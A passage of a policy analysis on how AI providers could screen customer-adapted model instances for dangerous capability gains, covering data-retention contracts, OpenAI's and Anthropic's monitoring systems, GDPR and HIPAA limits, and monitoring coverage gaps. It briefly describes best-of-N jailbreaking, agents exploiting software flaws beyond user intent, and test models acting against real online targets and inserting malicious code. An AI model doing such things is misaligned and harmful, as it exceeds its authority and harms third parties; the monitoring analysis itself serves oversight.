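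Limiting who sees the data, and in how much detail, is therefore a more useful protection than adding noise. The staff who schedule full tests need to know which instance to test and whether to test it for biology, cyber or autonomy, but they don't need a description of the company's work. The few people who check whether a flag is a labelling error need more detail, and the provider can log what they open and delete that material afterwards.

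Secure hardware could enforce some of these limits. A provider could run its classifiers and statistical tests in enclaves and allow only the tenant's name, the domain and the flag to leave. Tenants could inspect the published code to confirm that nothing else leaves. Unlike Google's system, which adds noise to everything it releases, this design would give the flag no formal privacy protection. The number of conversations looks manageable. According to Tandon, Google's system handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch, so the invented provider's 2 million weekly conversations would take about 20 batches. But those inputs are voice-note transcripts, which the system analyzes with a small model on ordinary processors. Long agent sessions would need far more computing, and possibly a larger model than the enclaves can yet run efficiently.

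## What contracts and data-protection law let a provider see

A provider needs permission to run even a good screen. Each tenant's contract determines whether the provider may keep the tenant's conversations, and data-protection law limits what the provider may do with them. Neither usually covers choosing instances for capability tests, so the provider has to work out whether it is allowed from rules about misuse, privacy and storage.

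### Abuse logs and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps *abuse monitoring logs* of all API use for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts and responses, and information derived from them, such as classifier results. A usage screen could use either the prompts and responses or the derived information.

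Customers who want OpenAI to keep less of their data can apply for one of two arrangements. *Modified abuse monitoring* leaves their content out of the abuse logs but still lets them use features that store data, such as saved conversations. *Zero data retention* (ZDR) also leaves content out of the logs, and it switches off some of that storage. For example, if a customer's software asks OpenAI to save a response, OpenAI ignores the request. Customers under either arrangement become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

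| Arrangement | Prompts and responses in abuse logs | Storage by other features |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| Modified abuse monitoring | No, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| Zero data retention | No, with rare exceptions | Only by features that ZDR does not cover |

Even zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them. Anthropic keeps data from its coding agent, Claude Code, when it needs the data to comply with the law or combat misuse.

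The features that ZDR does not cover matter more for a capability screen. Fine-tuning jobs, uploaded files and vector stores (searchable collections of documents) stay on OpenAI's systems until the customer deletes them, even under ZDR. OpenAI may therefore have a record of how a customer adapted its instance but not of what the customer uses it for. If a ZDR customer keeps its documents and agent memory on its own servers, OpenAI has no record of those adaptations either.

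### Counting without keeping conversations

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under ordinary ZDR, safety systems check each interaction separately. This can be enough to block a dangerous answer, but it cannot detect drift, because a provider that keeps nothing from March has nothing to compare with June. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some information.

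The hypothetical provider doesn't have to store much data. For each tenant, it could keep four numbers a week: total conversations, biology labels, cyber labels and long unattended runs. For 10,000 tenants, that is 40,000 numbers a week, or about 2 million a year. A cumulative-sum test needs even less, because the provider could update the week's total after each conversation, delete the conversation, and carry only the running sum into the next week. Clustering can work similarly if the provider assigns each summary to a saved cluster centre and keeps only the cluster's number.

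Without the conversations, though, the provider cannot reread them after a flag to check whether the labels were right. It would have to ask the customer or risk an unnecessary full test. It also cannot apply a better classifier to past use, and a hazard domain it adds in September will have no history from before then.

Keeping conversations for 30 days would allow those checks, but it wouldn't provide a baseline for slow drift. If the biology share of a tenant's use rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it rises only about 0.4 points in 30 days. To compare current use with a tenant's first three months, the provider needs counts from those months, whether or not it keeps the text.

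It is less clear whether current terms let a provider keep such counts. OpenAI says its abuse logs may contain customer content and, listed separately, information derived from it. Its two opt-outs exclude customer content from these logs, but their description does not mention classifier outputs. On a literal reading, a weekly count of biology labels could fit OpenAI's "system data" category, which includes usage statistics without customer content.

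A customer could object that a label reveals part of the prompt it came from, and that a year of labels could reveal a research programme. OpenAI already receives limited safety signals about zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers when its systems detect a risk, but a count that included harmless conversations would give it much more information. A provider would be safer if its contract explicitly mentioned the counts.

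In Claude Code, a customer's account owner can turn on productivity metrics. Anthropic does not apply zero data retention (ZDR) to those metrics, but it still doesn't store the text of prompts and outputs. A capability screen could use a similar opt-in setting, though customers with something to hide could leave it off.

### The 2026 dispute

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers with zero data retention (ZDR) to accept 30 days of retention to use its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule applied to models in the same class as Claude Mythos 5. These included Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model with more safeguards, particularly for cyber and biology. Customers could keep ZDR for Anthropic's other models.

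Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests that each look harmless.

Anthropic staff could not read retained conversations by default, though a small group of approved reviewers could do so when, for example, an automated system flagged one. A tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

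Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes financial, healthcare and legal firms as unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The GDPR requires a lawful purpose and a justified period for storage, but it doesn't ban 30-day storage as such.

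Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* records more specific objections. A customer that let another company hold its data might have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts with them. Many customers were also subject to rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff had the training and clearance to review this material.

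On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to detect patterns across interactions without giving up ZDR. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time was not enough. In an example reported by Channel Insider, someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

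Gogia said the disagreement was about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to the signals. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer.

OpenAI's terms allow exceptions that narrow this difference. OpenAI can make a model unavailable under ZDR for particular customers if it notifies them in writing. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which human reviewers can't access unless the law requires it. It may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

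On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic had developed EFS with more than 100 customers and gave eligible ones zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*).

There is evidence for the premise both companies share. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case supports analysing sessions together, but it doesn't settle whether the provider or the customer should hold them.

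### How the two systems work

Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for customers, summarises OpenAI's technical instructions for PSP. Together with OpenAI's own description, it gives these steps for a ZDR customer:

1. OpenAI's safety classifiers check the interaction.
2. If a classifier refers it for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
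3. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's cloud storage, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
5. Automated systems analyse related interactions together.
6. If they identify a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.

OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't read the conversations, even after an alert, unless the customer chooses to share them, for example to appeal. In August, OpenAI was developing a version that would store the data on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

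Convective points out that OpenAI's promise covers its personnel, and that automated systems still process the content. Customer-controlled keys protect the stored records, but the software still has to read the text to analyse it. Gogia therefore considers verification a bigger problem than feasibility. OpenAI has published a technical white paper on the system, but customers also need assurance that the running software matches it.

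Anthropic's system offers three separate options: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption with the customer's own keys, and fully automated review. A customer can choose any combination. For a customer that chooses all three, EFS works as follows:

1. The customer's cloud account stores its prompts and responses.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen credentials.
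3. If they detect a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer retrieves the case from its storage or through an API, and its security team investigates.

The system also looks for agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. It therefore covers both deliberate misuse and some behaviour relevant to autonomy.

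| | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS with all three options |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stored content is | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the system analyses | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the signal contains | Category and severity for OpenAI | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
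| Who receives it | OpenAI and the customer, who gets the full alert | The customer, who reports back to Anthropic |

The last row shows the main difference for a tenant screen. OpenAI receives a limited signal about a particular customer as soon as its system finds a risk. Anthropic sends flags directly to the customer, and its announcement describes no separate alert for its own staff. But Abdullahi reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, so Anthropic may learn the outcome after the customer has interpreted the flag.

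Customers can also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. According to Pogorelec, Amazon or Google then operates the safeguards for the deployments it manages, and the data stays in its environment. In those cases the cloud company may be better placed than Anthropic to screen these customers.

### Choosing tenants for the full test

Neither company presents its system as a screen for capability drift. OpenAI's alerts could still help choose instances for testing, because they link a type of risk to a customer. But an alert depends on signs of misuse or of an agent exceeding its authority, and an instance can gain capabilities without showing either. The software company that connected a debugger to its instance was testing its own products, so a misuse monitor may have had nothing to report.

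An alert's category and severity also can't show how a tenant's use divides among domains. OpenAI would learn that a tenant had a serious biology alert, but not whether biology made up 1% or 60% of its conversations. It also couldn't see a gradual rise in harmless virology work, which might be the change a capability screen needs to detect.

The records that PSP saves would not give a reliable domain share either, because they overrepresent conversations that the classifiers flag. Suppose a tenant has 2,000 conversations, 20 of them about biology. If the classifiers flag all 20 and a sampling rule selects 5% of the other 1,980, the system saves 119 conversations, and 17% of them are about biology, although the true share is 1%. The software could correct for this by counting each conversation the sampling rule selected as 20, but only if it recorded why it had saved each one.

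A provider that receives no signal about individual tenants cannot use their conversations to choose which instances get the full test. It could choose at random or look for recent fine-tuning jobs, but any other method needs the customer's help. For example, the customer could run the provider's classifiers in its own cloud account, where EFS already keeps conversations, and count the labels. The customer could then request a test if its use changed, or agree to send the provider a weekly message containing only the domain and whether the tenant had crossed the limit.

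The provider would usually need the customer's cooperation for the test as well. It can test fine-tuned weights on its own servers, but a realistic test of the whole instance also needs the tenant's documents, memory and tools. If those are in the customer's systems, a flag won't give the provider access to them.

### What the GDPR allows

The GDPR applies to *personal data*, meaning information about an identified or identifiable individual. The fact that 46% of a biotech company's conversations are about biology would not normally be personal data, because it describes a company, but the same fact about a self-employed consultant would be. A classifier has to read the conversations to produce that figure, and they may name employees, patients or clients, so the GDPR can apply to the labelling even when it does not apply to the count.

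A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. If a vaccine company has a model summarise reports from trial participants, the company is the controller and the AI provider is normally its processor. Article 28 allows a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A processor that starts to decide for itself why and how to process the data becomes a controller for that processing.

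The provider would probably be a controller for the screen, because choosing instances for a hazard test serves the provider's own purpose. An instruction in the standard contract might not change this, because the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions. The provider's role is clearer if a customer requests the screen for its own protection and decides how to use the results.

Article 28 also explains the objection about notifying customers, because a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor. A software company that handles data for its own clients therefore has to involve them before passing that data to an AI provider.

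As a controller, the provider would need a legal basis for the screen, most plausibly *legitimate interests* under Article 6. The provider must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it. Preventing help with biological weapons is a strong interest, but necessity is harder to show if counting labels inside the customer's cloud account would work as well as sending the conversations to the provider.

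*Purpose limitation*, in Article 5, prohibits an organisation from collecting data for one purpose and reusing it for an incompatible one. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. A provider whose screen immediately reduced conversations to counts, and who used those counts only to arrange a software test, would have a reasonable case that the reuse was compatible. The case would be much weaker if the sales department used the same counts to find customers for a biology product.

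Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. A classifier that reads a hospital's conversations processes patients' health data even if it reports only that the conversations are not about hazardous biology. One exception covers serious cross-border threats to health, but only where EU or national law provides for the processing. A provider would therefore find it easier to screen a hospital's conversations on the hospital's instructions.

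### Health-data agreements in the United States

In the United States, a hospital that gives patient information to an outside company generally needs a *business associate agreement* under the health-privacy law HIPAA. The company may use the information only as the agreement permits or the law requires. The agreement may allow use for the company's own "proper management and administration". A provider could argue that this includes safety screening, but the wording doesn't clearly cover capability tests. The agreement must also permit the company to de-identify patient information before it can do so. An agreement that allows a usage screen should therefore mention both the labelling and the counts.

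Such an agreement does not always require zero retention. Once OpenAI has set up an account for its private or safety retention arrangements, a customer with its healthcare addendum can process patient information through eligible services even when OpenAI retains data under those arrangements. A hospital might still refuse retention because of its own policies or promises to patients.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

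The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks with large effects across the EU. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it.

Measure 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter covers monitoring after release. Signatories collect information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and about the tools and access it has. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback, providing forms for reporting serious incidents, and watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. They also include privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata about the model's inputs and outputs. The measure does not require signatories to keep customers' conversations or to monitor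 each customer separately.

Measure 7.6 of the code is more relevant to drift. Under it, signatories update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined their earlier case for accepting a model's risks. Its examples include material changes in the model's capabilities from further training or additional tools, and in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

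These duties concern the model on the market, so one biotech company's new document store probably wouldn't require an updated report. If hundreds of customers connected similar tools and got much better results in virology, the earlier case for accepting the risks might no longer hold. A provider could detect such a trend from combined counts, even with differential privacy applied, without knowing which companies were involved. The code therefore supports monitoring customers as a group more than it supports flagging them individually.

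Customers rarely take over these duties by adapting a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, and adding documents or memory involves no training. The original developer keeps its duties, but they don't give it a general right to read its customers' conversations, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force.

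### How much the provider needs to know

One argument for provider access is that it can reveal misuse that customers would miss. If someone splits a project among accounts at five companies, each company may see only ordinary requests, while the provider can compare activity across all five. The provider also knows how to recognise and test for dangerous capabilities. A bank's security team may be good at investigating fraud but have nobody who can judge an unusual session on protein design.

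A customer also has reasons not to act on a flag. A full test could delay the customer's work or lead the provider to restrict a useful tool, while much of the harm from a dangerous instance would fall on other people. In a small company, the person who receives the flag may be the one whose work caused it. A system that sends flags only to the customer then depends on that person to report them honestly.

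A customer's conversations may contain its most valuable secrets, as well as other people's secrets. A law firm's client, for example, may never have agreed to let an AI company see privileged advice. Rules against reading stored conversations protect the client only while everyone follows them, and thieves or courts can still obtain the logs. These risks are much smaller if the provider has no readable copy.

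The customer may also be better at investigating a flag. A penetration-testing firm, for example, has its client's written permission on file. But regulated firms then have to staff the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

Demanding too much access can also reduce what the provider learns. If a bank refuses the 30-day rule and moves its work to another company's model, the first provider no longer sees any of that work, and the other company might monitor less. The first provider could reply that a bank without access to the provider's most capable model cannot turn that model into a dangerous instance, but this reply is weaker if the alternative model is nearly as capable.

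The provider can avoid part of this dispute in capability screening, because it can arrange a full test with only the tenant's name, the hazard domain and a flag. But it would have to rely on the customer to check for labelling errors.

A provider could make this limited signal a condition of access to its most capable models, as Anthropic did with retention. The contract would need to specify who could see the flag and what happens if the customer refuses a test, and prohibit using the flag for sales or competing research. The provider could also require the classifiers to run in secure hardware that confirms which program produced the result, to guard against a customer altering its counts.

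The contract would also have to let the provider run full tests on some unflagged customers, since it needs them for its audit sample.

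## Which tenants and activity the telemetry misses

*Coverage* is the fraction of tenants and activity that usage records can show. Zero-retention contracts reduce it, but a provider can also lose sight of customers because another company runs the model, because the customer runs it, or because a setting has switched off the logging. A provider needs to measure coverage in three ways:

- *Tenant coverage* is the fraction of tenants for which it has any usable records.
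- *Activity coverage* is the fraction of one tenant's conversations and agent sessions in those records.
- *Adaptation coverage* is the fraction of the changes to a tenant's instance that the provider can inspect, including training data, documents, memory, skills and tools.

A provider can monitor nearly all of its tenants and still miss a large share of activity. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's confidential share-sale filing, says that two unnamed customers each brought in 12% of the company's annual revenue. A provider that monitored every tenant except two of that size might miss the activity behind about a quarter of its revenue.

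Missing records for part of a tenant's activity can distort its domain shares. OpenAI lets an organisation choose different retention settings for different projects, and Anthropic sets retention separately for each workspace on its own platform. Suppose a vaccine company has 1,000 conversations in a marketing workspace, 10 of them about biology, and 1,000 in a laboratory workspace, 900 of them about biology. If only the marketing workspace keeps records, the company's biology share appears to be 1% instead of about 46%.

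Adaptation coverage can be low even if the provider reads every prompt. If retrieval has drawn on only 300 of the 50,000 protocols in the company's document store, the provider has seen 0.6% of the protocols the instance could use. The same applies to agent memory. When the model calls an outside tool, the provider may see the request and the result, but not the program behind the tool or what else the tool can do.

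Some of the evidence also disappears. Skills that run in OpenAI's temporary containers are deleted when the container expires, and companies that run third-party tool servers set their own retention rules for the data they receive. A provider that flags a tenant in June may therefore be unable to reconstruct the instance as it was in May.

### When a cloud company runs the model

Many businesses buy Claude or OpenAI's models through Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Anthropic is formally the seller of Claude on Bedrock and its terms govern the use, while AWS hosts the model and bills customers, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*. Anthropic therefore has a legal relationship with these customers but cannot see their conversations, because AWS does not share retained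 prompts and responses with a model's developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

But Amazon also sells access through a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data, so knowing that a customer reaches Claude through Amazon isn't enough to determine which company could screen that customer.

What AWS keeps depends on the model:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection |
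|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic for up to 30 days, except for some customers until the end of 2026 |
| Most OpenAI models | Traffic flagged by a classifier, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Nothing under the rule for OpenAI models |

AWS could calculate domain shares for most Fable 5 customers. For OpenAI's models, it would have only suspicious conversations and no ordinary ones to compare them with, unless it also counted labels as requests arrived. If a company moved its virology work from Fable 5 to gpt-oss, the stored records would make it seem to have stopped that work.

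Coverage can also rise suddenly. Customers eligible for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero retention for Fable 5 on Bedrock through 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days. In January, a screen could wrongly flag the new records as a burst of new activity. Whoever runs the screen should log every change in coverage and start a new baseline for the affected tenants.

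### Networks and computers out of reach

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a version of Claude for American government users on AWS's Secret and Top Secret networks. Anthropic is willing to serve any number of authorised users there without requiring the classifiers that block dangerous biology and chemistry. The networks are isolated, so usage records would not normally reach a company's ordinary monitoring systems. Security clearances and controlled premises reduce the risk of misuse, but they don't show whether an instance has become more capable.

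The same report describes a life-sciences company that can exempt up to 10,000 people from the blocking classifiers. These users are a different case, because a provider can stop blocking a conversation and still record its topic. This requires software that keeps blocking and recording separate, which Anthropic's software did not always do.

From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off the biology classifiers for contractors who gave feedback on Claude's answers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's second such report, says this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting also turned off the log of classifier flags, so these users would have shown zero flags whatever they asked about. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could run a new classifier over them after discovering the mistake. Apart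 from deliberate safety testing, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

A screen should record how many conversations the classifier processed as well as how many it labelled. The provider could also send a conversation known to be about biology through every route to the model each day and investigate whenever the classifier doesn't label it.

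Open-weight models leave the largest gap. OpenAI can't see what people do with a copy of gpt-oss on their own computers. It has no complete list of these users, and nobody knows how many there are, so tenant coverage can't be calculated for them. A cloud company that hosts such a model is better placed to monitor its use. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes running automated classifiers on customers' Nova Forge models without letting staff read the prompts or outputs. A similar arrangement could count usage by domain.

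### What providers have published

No major provider appears to have published the fraction of its customers' traffic that it can monitor, but Anthropic has published figures for its own staff's use of its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the main sampling rates from August: 25% of potentially consequential tool calls from the most common coding agents, 0.2% of other API traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of all traffic, applied inconsistently. A second monitor covered more of the traffic, but only the models' outputs. Anthropic later extended monitoring to most other internal agent use, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

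Those rates would be far too low for screening individual tenants. A tenant with 2,000 conversations would contribute 500 to the sample at a rate of 25%, but only four at 0.2%. A tenant would need a million conversations to have 2,000 sampled at the lower rate.

Anthropic said much less about its customers. The February report says the company knows less about how outsiders use Claude than about its own use. It also says Anthropic had given less priority to after-the-fact monitoring for chemical and biological misuse, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. The 30-day retention rule in June was a step toward more such monitoring, but it covered only the most capable models.

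Revenue gives a rough idea of how much of Anthropic's business passes through other companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The share of conversations that Anthropic can't see could be higher or lower than 48%, because prices differ between models, some marketplace sales may be for products where Anthropic holds the data, and some direct customers have zero data retention.

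### Many users behind one account

When a reseller buys access to a model and builds it into a product for its own customers, the provider may see all of those customers as one tenant. AWS makes its customers responsible for what their end users put into Bedrock, but this rule doesn't identify those users to AWS.

Suppose a software company resells access through one account to 500 laboratories and offices. Each has 200 conversations a week, and 1% of all conversations are about biology. One laboratory then raises its biology share from 1% to 50%. With the biology classifier used earlier (90% sensitivity and 98% specificity), the change adds about 86 biology labels to an expected weekly total of 2,880. This is an increase of 1.6 standard deviations, which is too small to trigger a flag. If the laboratory had its own account, its expected labels would rise from about 6 to 92, and almost any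 test would detect the change.

Even if the provider flagged the reseller, it would be unsure what to test. The adapted instance belongs to the laboratory and has its own documents and memory, which a test of the reseller's standard product would miss. The reseller could label each customer's requests with a random code unique to that customer, so that the provider could screen customers separately without knowing their names. The reseller could also run the screen itself.

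A customer can also spread a project over several accounts, sometimes for ordinary reasons such as separate department budgets. A rise in the share of conversations about biology that is obvious in one account with 2,000 conversations may be too weak to flag in any of ten accounts with 200 each. The provider can combine accounts that share an owner or a bill, but it can't include accounts the customer holds with competing companies.

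Customers can commonly switch to another company's model. Vercel, for example, passes requests to many companies' models. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, overtook Google there in July 2026 to become second by volume. If a customer moves its virology questions to another company's model, the first provider sees only a decline in usage. Finally, people who want to avoid attention can disguise their activity.

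### Why the missing tenants are unusual

Customers choose their arrangements, and those with the most sensitive work have the strongest reasons to choose confidential ones, which keep them out of the records. The provider therefore can't assume that the visible tenants are representative and scale up its results from them. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

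The specialised material that gives some customers a reason for secrecy could also make an adapted model more capable in a hazardous domain. A drug company with unpublished virus research has more to lose from a leak than a travel agency does, and that research could make its instance better at hazardous biology. A defence contractor's security team is in the same position in cyber.

Not every confidential customer fits this pattern. Banks, law firms and hospitals also want zero retention, mostly to protect information unrelated to weapons or hacking. OpenAI's customers also need approval for special retention controls to store data in any region outside the United States, and in most regions those controls keep their content out of the ordinary abuse logs. A Japanese publisher could be missing from the logs for that reason alone. The unseen group might therefore have more gains than the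 visible one or fewer, and there are no records of its activity from which to tell.

### What this does to sensitivity

Let *v* be the fraction of tenants that the provider can see, *s* the screen's sensitivity among them, and *r* how many times as common capability gains are among unseen tenants. The screen never flags an unseen tenant, so its overall sensitivity is:

overall sensitivity = s × v / (v + r × (1 − v))

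The fraction on the right is the share of all gains that occur among visible tenants. Suppose the invented provider can see 6,000 of its 10,000 tenants, 100 tenants have a material gain, and the screen catches 70% of the gains among visible tenants.

| Gains among unseen tenants | Gains in visible group | Gains caught | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as common | 75 | 52 or 53 | 53% |
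| Equally common | 60 | 42 | 42% |
| Three times as common | 33 | 23 | 23% |
| Ten times as common | 13 | 9 | 9% |

An audit of visible tenants would show a sensitivity of about 70% in every row. Improving the classifier would help little in the lower rows. If 60% of tenants are visible and gains are three times as common among the rest, even a perfect classifier would catch only a third of all gains. Raising coverage to 80%, with the same threefold difference and 70% sensitivity among visible tenants, would lift overall sensitivity from 23% to 40%.

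### Random tests in the unseen group

The provider can treat unseen tenants as a separate group and choose some of them at random for the full test. It needs only a list of their names and access to their instances, not their conversations.

These tests would be a better use of money than the same number of random tests on visible, unflagged tenants, because no screen has already picked out the unseen tenants with gains. If gains are equally common among unseen and visible tenants, about one unseen tenant in 100 has one, compared with one in 315 among visible, unflagged tenants. If gains are three times as common among unseen tenants, the figures are one in 60 and one in 568. Both comparisons assume that the screen wrongly flags 5% of visible tenants without a gain. The provider still needs to test some visible tenants, because that is the only way to measure *s*.

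A sample of 300 randomly chosen unseen tenants gives only a rough estimate of *r*. The provider would expect to find three gains if *r* is 1 and five if *r* is 3, but if *r* is 1, it would still find five or more about 18% of the time.

Refusals could distort the estimate more than sampling error does. If the provider draws 300 tenants, 200 agree to a test, and three of those 200 have gains, the rate among volunteers is 1.5%. The rate in the whole sample could be anywhere from 1%, if no refuser has a gain, to 34%, if all of them do. The contract therefore needs to commit tenants to testing before the draw. AWS already reserves the right to ask customers about their use after a suspected violation, and to suspend those who don't answer. A duty to accept random tests would go further, because it would apply to customers under no suspicion.

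AWS or the model's developer would have to draw the sample of Bedrock tenants, and the two would have to agree on who runs the tests. Resellers would have to supply lists of their customers.

### Tests that the customer runs

A customer could run the provider's test inside its own systems and report the score. This is the most complete test of an adapted instance, because it includes the private documents, memory and tools that the provider cannot copy. It may also be the only practical option on a classified network.

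The obvious weakness is that the customer benefits from a low score. Even an honest customer would get one if it ran the test with too few tokens, so the provider has to set the token limit and the number of attempts. The provider could also have an independent tester repeat some of the runs. Distributing the test is also difficult because good questions about dangerous biology are sensitive, and a customer that has seen them could tune its instance to fail.

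Tests with live tools can cause harm too. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten of the runs, according to ai.rud.is, the models acted against real targets online. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its August report, so it relied on AISI's account of what its model had done. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to precautions. An ordinary company testing an agent already connected to its internal network would need to take at least as much care, and would probably have less expertise.

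### Records without conversations

The easiest remedy is to monitor the adaptation itself. A provider that runs fine-tuning can record the date, the base model and the amount of training data without keeping any of the tenant's later conversations. According to Anthropic's February report, the company filters fine-tuning data for harmful content and automatically checks that the tuned model remains harmless, apart from a few low-risk cases negotiated individually. The report lists these checks among the protections for Anthropic's less capable models. Adding a short capability test at the same point would cover tenants with zero retention as easily as other tenants.

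The provider could record when a tenant adds a tool, what type it is and whether the agent may use it without approval, while discarding the text of the request. These records would be patchy, because a tool called "search" might query a recipe collection or a database of software flaws, and some agents connect to their tools entirely within the customer's software.

Incomplete records can still help decide which tenants to sample for random tests. Suppose 800 of the 4,000 unseen tenants have recently fine-tuned a model or added a tool, and half of the group's 67 gains are among them. Testing 300 of those 800 would find about 12 gains, compared with five from testing 300 drawn from the whole group. As in the visible group, some tests would still have to go to the other 3,200.

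None of these remedies covers people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves, unless they volunteer to take part. The developer's main chance to measure what adaptation could do is before it releases the weights, which is when OpenAI did so for gpt-oss.
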